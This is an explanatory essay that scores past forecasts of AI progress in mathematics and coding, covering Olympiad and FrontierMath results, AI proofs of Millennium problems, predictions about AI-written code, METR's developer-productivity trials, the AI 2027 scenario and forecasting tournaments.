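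Christiano had agreed to score the bet in bits. Yudkowsky had given an AI gold a 16% chance and Christiano had given it 8%, so Yudkowsky earned log₂(16 ÷ 8), or one bit, of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned log₂(92 ÷ 84), about an eighth of a bit. Christiano had also written that if he lost, he might raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) from 25% to 40%, but by less if the AI won without solving the hardest problem. He had given AI a 4% chance of solving that problem. Both systems failed on the sixth problem, which was the hardest, so the smaller revision applied.

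Christiano admitted that he had almost no trend to extrapolate and had never worked in the field. The best argument for a higher figure came from a reader who had won an Olympiad silver medal in 2016 and later sat on a contest jury. This reader thought winning gold would be far easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem, because most contests include several problems of standard types. A program that handled those types well might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving the sixth problem. In 2025, AI did score 35 points without solving the sixth problem, although the reader had been imagining specialised solvers.

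Forecasts made closer to the event were better. In early July 2025, Metaculus users expected a publicly available language model to reach gold in January 2026 (Metaculus, 2023). The two systems that reached gold that July were not public, so this forecast was less wrong than it looks.

### FrontierMath

Olympiad problems take a strong student an hour or two. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that can take a specialist hours or days. A program can check the answers. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

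In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts against the results. Todd writes about AI and belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In 2025 he forecast that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected lower scores. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

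Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also treated equal gains in percentage points as equal amounts of progress, when a rise from 2% to 4% was comparable to one from 10% to 20%.

A score can't double once it passes 50%, but the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, can keep doubling. Scores were 2% in November 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those points gives about 64% for September 2026, while a constant growth rate in the odds gives about 85%. The second method comes closer to 94%, but two points are weak evidence of a trend, and it is easy to choose the right scale afterwards. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better from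 then on.

He also doubted that a model that could solve hard problems with known answers would soon produce new ideas. Many mathematicians shared that doubt, and one had bet on it.

### Daniel Litt's bet

Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, has left an unusually full record of changing his mind. In March 2025 he thought that models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, thought it would happen sooner, and they made a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250 that, by 2030, AI would not be able to write number theory papers on its own that matched those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. At those odds, the bet made sense for Litt only if he gave Besiroglu at most a 25% chance of winning.

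The Olympiad result that July did not persuade Litt. In a comment that Willison (2025) preserved, he called it immensely impressive, then asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "clearly on the horizon" and answered "Obviously not." He pointed out that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He thought that models might struggle with long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data, and that unclear rewards might leave developers without a clear signal of success to train on. The proof arrived sixteen months later. But Litt had said only that it was not clearly on the horizon, and he had added that some or all of the obstacles might soon be overcome.

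By February 2026, Litt expected to lose the bet. In a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote that he had not been "correctly calibrated" even about the models that already existed. He thought the mood of his comments was more at fault than their content, which had been cautious. His July remark fits that description.

He conceded the bet in early August, after OpenAI announced that its new model, Astra, had produced ten significant results on long-standing problems. No AI paper had yet met the bet's terms, but he expected one to do so very soon. If he had put his chance of losing at exactly 25%, spread evenly over the period of the bet, then his chance of losing within 17 months was about 8%. Losing at those odds is 3.6 bits of surprise, the same as for Christiano's loss. The surprise was greater if his actual estimate was below 25%.

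Litt explained that he had wrongly assumed models would do mathematics much as people do, so that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. The models were actually good at a small part of what mathematicians do. He had also noticed that they had far more knowledge than any person but still produced no great research, and concluded that they lacked some necessary skills. They acquired some of those skills faster than he expected, and managed without others because they were so strong elsewhere. Similarly, Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) in June 2026 that the models lacked an understanding of "why it is that we're doing what we're doing". One of them solved a problem with a million-dollar prize that September, and it may well have still lacked that understanding.

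### A Millennium problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. By mid-2026 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Several groups of forecasters had estimated when AI would solve another.

Todd reports the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers in a December 2024 survey. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* shows the date implied by play-money bets on Manifold. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median of 277 experts. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, but in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Reynolds interviewed a superforecaster, Dan Mayland, whose forecast differed. The last row of the table comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the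 undecidability* (2024), which had only 17 forecasters.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | December 2024 | AI solves a problem such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 |
| Manifold traders | July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem | March 2034 |
| LEAP experts | August–September 2025 | AI solves one or gives substantial help | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
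| Mayland | 2025 | same as LEAP | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | AI solves one | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| Metaculus users | June 2026 | AI solves one alone and a journal publishes the proof | December 2035 |

LEAP's median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are close to what someone would get by ignoring AI altogether. People had solved one Millennium problem in 25 years. If that rate of 0.04 a year continued, the chance of another solution within t years would be 1 − e^(−0.04t), or about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Some pessimists on the panel cited this record. But the experts disagreed widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% by 2030 and another quarter giving 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that, across the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the total uncertainty.

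The optimists often cited DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. One pessimist cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

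The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that the speed can become infinite. The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force, which creates a vortex that spins faster and faster as its core shrinks. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

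The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six problems on 1 September, after rumours that someone had solved two of them. Up to 10,000 copies worked at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher. Brown was speaking after the event, as an employee of the company that benefits from it. OpenAI also thought the attempt worth making, which suggests it gave success a small probability rather than none. Diego Córdoba had less reason to exaggerate. He and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method that the model used, and he told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

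Hassabis was therefore right about the problem and only a few months off on the date, but wrong about which company would produce the result. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with predicting such a breakthrough in July 2025. Gary Marcus had called that forecast "pure fantasy".

On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge announced a solution that goes further than OpenAI's. They had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, and Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its attempt only after hearing about their work. OpenAI replied that neither its staff nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to train its models. The dispute bears on who deserves credit, and perhaps on how much the model achieved without human ideas, but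 not on whether the proof is correct.

Clay has not awarded the prize, and OpenAI says it won't claim it. Clay's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so it can't recognise a solution before late 2028. LEAP's question depends on Clay's decision, and Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because he had spotted the two-year rule. He will probably earn a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 on that question, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline. His 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median, better reflects what he expected of the technology.

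### The release of 6 October

Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the collection within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

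OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was a little over 9%. Even if specialists had given every problem a well-calibrated 9% chance of being solved, hundreds of the solutions would still have surprised them.

However, few mathematicians would have said 9% about the most famous result, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Tim Santens had considered such a proof "complete science fiction", according to his short signed statement in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' statements that the site's hosts began two days after the release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) that a human who had proved the same thing would get "an instant Fields Medal", the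 highest honour for mathematicians under 40.

Roman Sauer found that two of the solutions used the same trick, one of his own favourites, although the problems seemed unrelated to him. "I am stunned," he wrote. Henry Bradford wrote of "disorientation and bewilderment". Henry Wilton was more angry than surprised, partly because OpenAI had published its successes without saying how often it had failed.

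Xiaolei Wu's statement is the most useful for judging forecasts. Wu checked the section on group theory and found almost all the major open problems in the field. "I had expected this day to arrive," Wu wrote, "but maybe something like one year later." If that is accurate, Wu correctly predicted what AI would be able to do and missed the date by less than almost anyone in the forecasting record. But Wu had not published the expectation beforehand, so hindsight bias may have affected Wu's memory of it.

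Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who had helped Marcus test DALL-E 2, called his post about the release *The Mathocalypse*. One result he discussed was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof invents a completely new construction. LEAP's pessimists had doubted that models could do this. One had written that AI could apply known techniques, but that the results would be very easy for top mathematicians. The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is closer to applying known techniques, since its paper presents the main contribution as making two existing methods work together, but it certainly would not have been very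 easy for top mathematicians.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself makes no sense. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the hypothesis says, ζ(s) is zero only where the real part of s is exactly 1/2. These zeros control how far the number of primes below x can stray from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than x^(1/2). The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, as OpenAI's model proved it, says that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. The weaker result allows an error of around 10²¹ in that count, and the full hypothesis one of around 10¹².

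In August, two months before the October release, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. It failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line the hypothesis predicts from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may well have described the August result fairly, but it was a poor guide to how soon a proof would come.

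On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that several checking programs accepted every step. Alpöge had started from an argument that works for a simpler relative of the hypothesis and found a setting where a similar one might work. From then on, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". By his timeline, the work began with one of OpenAI's October results and took less than six weeks. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been writing a proof, without AI, which runs to more than 900 pages and is unfinished.

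Yudkowsky wrote after the announcement that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". The figure is correct, and Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, traces it to a Metaculus question. But it was the median of many forecasts of when anyone would settle the hypothesis, with or without AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many Metaculus users don't keep their forecasts up to date. He thinks they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

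The forecast date had been moving quickly. In November 2025 it was December 2059, according to a related Metaculus question (isinlor, 2020), and in July 2026 it was still in the 2040s. If the 2059 date meant an even chance within 34 years, it gave about a 2% chance of a proof within the next twelve months, or 5.6 bits of surprisal. This twelve-month figure measures the surprise better than the 2035 figure, because almost any forecast looks bad when judged by the chance it gave to a particular week.

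In October 2026 Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, suggested that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. Mowshowitz also reproduces an answer in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and described any estimate above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. At 0.05%, the surprise is 11 bits, the largest in this record.

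A tiny Manifold market, *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, did better. In February 2026, its sixteen traders gave 20% to a proof by people and AI working together, 3% to one by AI alone and 75% to no proof. They may have been lucky, but they gave a reasonable probability and rated the right method most likely. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that a dinner companion asked him, the night before the announcement, whether a proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, because of the October result.

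Traders then rushed to change their forecasts for P versus NP, another of Clay's seven problems. The question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz reports that on a real-money market, the probability of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. He thinks 5% was too low but calls the jump an overreaction.

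### Why mathematics moved so fast

Reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries things and learns from the results, works best when something can mark each attempt cheaply and correctly. A developer gives the model a problem x and collects a batch of attempted solutions y. A program then gives each attempt a mark r, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common version of the method, training changes the model in the direction

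average of (r − r̄) × ∇ log P(y | x)

where r̄ is the average mark in the batch, P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that attempt, and ∇ stands for the change that raises it fastest. Suppose that 2 of 16 attempts are right. Then r̄ is 0.125, each right attempt gets a weight of 0.875 and each wrong one −0.125, and the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the two that worked. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need many problems that the model can sometimes solve, and mathematics supplies them at every level of difficulty.

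Checking also helps after training. A model that finds a valid proof once in a thousand tries has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 tries, but this is useful only if something can pick out the valid proof from thousands of failures. Lean can do that without a human reader. By late November, according to Aaronson, OpenAI and others had not needed to retract any AI result that came with a Lean proof, though they had retracted several without one. Formal checking can't be the whole explanation, since more than half of the October results had no complete Lean proof. The models had also become very good at ordinary mathematical argument.

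In August and September 2025, LEAP forecasters with high forecasts commonly pointed out that mathematics is verifiable and clearly structured, and some thought Navier–Stokes might suit AI. Most of them expected gradual improvements in language models, combined with tools such as Lean, to be enough. Many of those with low forecasts thought AI would need an entirely new design. One pessimist argued that training a model to surpass experts might be a different problem from training it to match them, because someone has to create the tasks and the rewards. Litt had a similar worry about unclear rewards. But Lean can check a proof that no human could have written, so developers did not need experts who were better than the model.

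The Oxford forecasts about jobs had relied on the same principle, which gave the wrong answer for pictures and the right one for mathematics. But the principle is little help in predicting dates. Programs that check proofs had existed for decades, yet as late as 2022 Christiano pointed out that few people had invested in automated theorem proving. Forecasters who understood the principle also had to guess when companies would start investing heavily in the problem, as Google had done with Go.

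Outsiders also had trouble seeing how good the best models were. OpenAI was still training the model that solved Navier–Stokes when it gave the model the problem, and Claude's August result came from a version the public could not use. Wu had tried many times to settle one of the October problems with ChatGPT, and later guessed that those attempts failed because the model was older or had too little computing time.

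## When did AI progress more slowly than experts expected?

In almost every case so far, AI reached a capability sooner than experts expected. But experts have also predicted dates that turned out to be too early, sometimes by decades. A forecaster who corrects only for the early arrivals will expect progress too soon.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
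| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers | 1958 | a computer is world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | came true 29 years late |
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | a computer discovers and proves an important theorem within ten years | first plausible case in 1996 | true beyond dispute |
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars within five years | a driverless taxi service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 | driverless taxis in several American cities |
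| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | "complete autonomy" in about two years | ten years later, owners still had to supervise their cars | late |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | cars without steering wheels in ride-hailing by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company in 2022 | abandoned |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | deep learning beats radiologists within five years | better on some narrow tasks | more radiologists than in 2016 |
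| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | about 50% at his own company, 22% elsewhere | over 80% at Anthropic, about half elsewhere |
| *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5% | models have since saturated it |

### Chess, cars and X-rays

Simon and Newell had some reason for excitement in 1958. Two years earlier, their program Logic Theorist had proved dozens of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*. But one program's success was weak evidence of further progress, and searching for answers gets harder very quickly as problems get longer.

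If their chess prediction is treated like the Go forecasts, as an even chance within ten years, it implied about a 7% chance of waiting at least 39 years, or 3.9 bits of surprisal. Bill Gates's surprise at the biology exam was just as large, but in his case AI progressed faster than expected. By the same method, the surprisal of Musk's 2015 forecast had reached 5 bits by the end of 2025. Musk and the two chess forecasters all sounded surer than an even chance, so these figures understate their surprisal.

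Self-driving prototypes were covering long distances on public roads when Brin and Musk made their predictions. But a good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. If a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles, a journalist who takes a 20-mile ride has a 98% chance of seeing nothing go wrong. A million such cars driving 30 miles a day would need rescuing 30,000 times a day. American drivers have a fatal crash about once in 85 million miles, so a company has to make a car far more reliable after the car starts to look finished.

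Hinton told an audience in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a running list of prominent predictions, counts this as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

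Those numbers show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they don't test his prediction, which was about accuracy. By 2020 Google researchers had reported a program that read mammograms better than six radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Radiologists also examine patients, perform procedures and advise other doctors, and a program that excels at reading mammograms may be useless for reading brain scans.

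### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, according to the transcript. In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. He thought programmers would still have to specify what they wanted. Later accounts often omit the "may", and Fortune (2026) gives the time frame for the 90 percent forecast as six to nine months.

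He didn't say whose code he meant. The kinder reading is that he meant Anthropic's.

| | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | about 50% | 22% |
| Early 2026 | 70–90% | 27% |
| Spring 2026 | over 80% | 52% |

The first Anthropic figure comes from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published about seven months after the forecast. It estimates how much of the code that Anthropic's staff had merged, or accepted into the company's shared programs, was written by AI. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports the second figure, which an Anthropic spokesperson supplied. The third is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

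The other column uses developers' own estimates, collected by DX, a company that sells tools for measuring developer productivity. DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report* covers 266 companies, and its *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) covers more than 400, so part of the rise may come from the change in sample. Google's share of new code written by AI is well above that average. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that it rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% a year later and 75% in 2026.

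On either reading, the forecast failed by its deadline of September 2025. The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot to grade the forecast, and it gave an F. Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as about a 65% chance within six months, so the failure amounts to 1.5 bits of surprise, which is small compared with most of the surprises in mathematics. AI wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, so anyone who expected little change was much further from the truth than Amodei.

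His account of the result is harder to defend. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and he limited the claim to "many teams" only after Benioff pressed him. Redwood Research found that such teams were a minority.

The twelve-month forecast about lines of code came due in March 2026, but it said only what "may" happen, so almost no outcome could prove it wrong. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. The company as a whole had not reached that point. That same month, Amodei said that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This is a much stronger claim than the earlier forecast, and its deadline is January 2027.

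Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because AI tends to write more of them than a person would. Among DX's companies, the typical set of changes that a developer submits for review grew from 44 lines to 72 in under a year. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

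### A trial that went the wrong way

METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested productivity directly. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues describe a trial with 16 developers, who worked on large open-source projects that they had known for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin toss decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. Most of them used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude models from early 2025. The trial measured

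S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so −50% would mean that AI halved the time.

| | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| **Measured** | **+19%** |

The trial had so few developers that its measurement is imprecise, and the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. The forecasts are still good evidence because the experts made them in advance and had a detailed description of the trial. They could usually earn up to $50 for accuracy, although a forecast of the ratio that was off by 0.2 reduced the payment by only $2.

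The developers' estimate afterwards is the more troubling mistake because they had just done the work. They were wrong specifically about AI, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times.

A simple model explains how a useful tool can slow someone down. Suppose a job takes time t by hand, asking the AI and checking its answer takes time c, and the answer is usable with probability p. If it isn't usable, the developer does the job by hand after all. The expected time with AI is c + (1 − p)t, which is less than t only if

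c ÷ t < p

These developers knew their projects so well that t was small. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten conventions, which kept p low. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Four of them fit this model, and the fifth is over-optimism, which would have led developers to keep using AI when it wasn't helping.

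### METR's later results

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both uncertainty ranges include zero.

By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It considers the new results unreliable and probably too low, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most.

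METR's other methods have given higher figures, but they also have weaknesses. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven METR staff would have taken between 1.5 and 13 times as long to do their tasks without AI. But it covers only tasks for which they had chosen to use AI, and a language model estimated how long the work would have taken without it.

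In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. The typical respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among different people at about that time.

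METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued from the growth in Anthropic's code that AI had more than doubled the output of the company's researchers, but some of his colleagues disagree.

The slowdown in early 2025 was probably real for those developers and tools, but the result is now out of date. The economists forecast that the work would take 39% less time, which is equivalent to working 1.6 times as fast. That is near the middle of the survey's range for 2026, so they may have been wrong mainly about the year.

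### A scenario with numbers in it

METR's first trial also undermined part of a much more ambitious forecast. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. The scenario made many predictions that others could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared these with events and expressed each result as a percentage of the scenario's pace. At a pace of 50%, progress that takes six months in the scenario takes a year.

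In February 2026 they estimated that overall progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, as more data came in. At 75%, eighteen months of predicted progress takes two years.

The clearest shortfall was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives a model real bug reports and tests whether its code changes fix them. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% at the time of publication to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain. People in a separate forecasting survey also expected too much progress, predicting 88% for the end of 2025, when the real figure was 81%. By June 2026 Anthropic was describing SWE-bench as saturated, so the delay was about a year at most.

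OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, although its valuation passed $500 billion four months later than in the scenario. The benefit of AI to AI research is well behind schedule, partly because the scenario's starting value was too high. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, explains that it set that value before METR had published its trial. It now thinks the gain at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year.

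In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate again, to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The new range isn't strictly comparable with the 65%, because they had dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025. They consider their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, and they see no sign that China has merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

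AI progress can also be slower than the scenario without being slower than forecasters expected. Lifland's median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers was 2030, later than the scenario's date, and he now thinks his caution was right.

### What separates the slow cases from the fast ones?

Physical work makes mistakes dangerous and testing slow, which helps to explain the slow progress of self-driving cars. People had expected physical labour to be automated first, but Altman admitted in 2022 that automation was happening in the opposite order. Physical work doesn't explain the other cases here, because radiologists read images on a screen and METR's developers worked on text.

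Salesmanship doesn't explain much more. Three of the four missed forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger came from chief executives: Amodei's on code, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be unusually bold. Counting Altman's forecast as a miss is also debatable, since Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The one success the site lists is Yudkowsky's forecast on Olympiad gold, though he had publicly said only that the probability was at least 16%.

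A commercial interest in AI is a good reason to distrust an executive's account of whether a forecast came true, but it is a poor predictor of whether the next forecast will. The economists in METR's study were the most optimistic group, although they had no AI product to sell. Demis Hassabis, who did have a product to sell, was nearly right about Navier–Stokes.

The gap between capability and adoption accounts for more of the shortfall. In autumn 2025 the companies in DX's survey were 68 percentage points short of Amodei's forecast of 90%. Anthropic was 40 points short, although its staff had strong reasons to use its models. The other 28 points roughly measure slower adoption elsewhere, though the two sources count code differently.

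Even where people adopt AI, it may speed up only part of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive AI tools had together raised the number of changes they made to code by 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and the number of releases by 30%. In four app stores there were moderately more new apps, but people didn't spend any more time using apps overall. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, then

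overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

A 180% rise means s is 2.8. The overall speed-up is then 1.5 if f is one half and 1.3 if f is one third, close to the figures for projects and releases.

Adoption is sometimes fast, though. ChatGPT's popularity surprised people who knew the technology well, and participants in the 2025 forecasting survey underestimated AI companies' revenue by a factor of about two. People start paying for AI quickly, but the organisations they work for take longer to produce more with it.

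The two groups differ most in how reliable the AI has to be. Scott Alexander's bet required one correct picture in ten, and a mathematician needs only one valid proof from thousands of attempts. A driverless car has to get nearly every mile right, and a hospital can't keep only a radiologist's good readings. In both situations, AI saves time when c ÷ t < p. When Lean checks a proof, the checking time c is negligible compared with t, the months a person might need, so even a tiny p is enough. The developers in METR's study had to check everything themselves on tasks they could have finished in two hours, so c was a much larger share of t.

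SWE-bench Verified doesn't fit this account, because a program checks the answers there too. Scores had risen from almost zero to 72% in about a year and a half, and forecasters expected the rapid gains to continue for a few more months. The Metaculus users who gave Alphabet a 90% chance of winning the 2022 protein contest had also just seen a major success.

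## How accurate are recorded forecasts of AI progress?

All the cases so far, fast or slow, are ones that somebody thought worth telling. Tournaments and surveys avoid this selection bias because the organisers write the questions before anyone knows the answers, so unsurprising outcomes count as much as surprising ones. Several now have AI results that can be scored. They give different impressions of how good forecasters are, partly because forecasters can do badly in two separate ways.

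### Too slow or too sure

When people forecast a number, such as a benchmark score, they usually give a median and a range. If outcomes keep landing on the same side of their medians, the forecasts are biased. If outcomes land outside the ranges more often than they should, the forecasters may be overconfident, meaning that their ranges are too narrow. But bias can push outcomes outside the ranges too, so it matters on which side they fall. The table shows what happens to 80% ranges when errors follow a bell curve. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical size of an error.)

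| Forecaster | Outcomes above the range | Inside it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Right width, but median one standard deviation too low | 39% | 60% | 1% |
| Right median, but range half as wide as it should be | 26% | 48% | 26% |

A forecaster in the middle row should expect faster progress. That change would not help a forecaster in the bottom row, who needs to express more uncertainty.

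### Superforecasters against specialists

The early forecasts of Olympiad gold came from a tournament that was mostly about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and domain experts working through four stages of forecasting and argument. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written arguments that improved other people's predictions.

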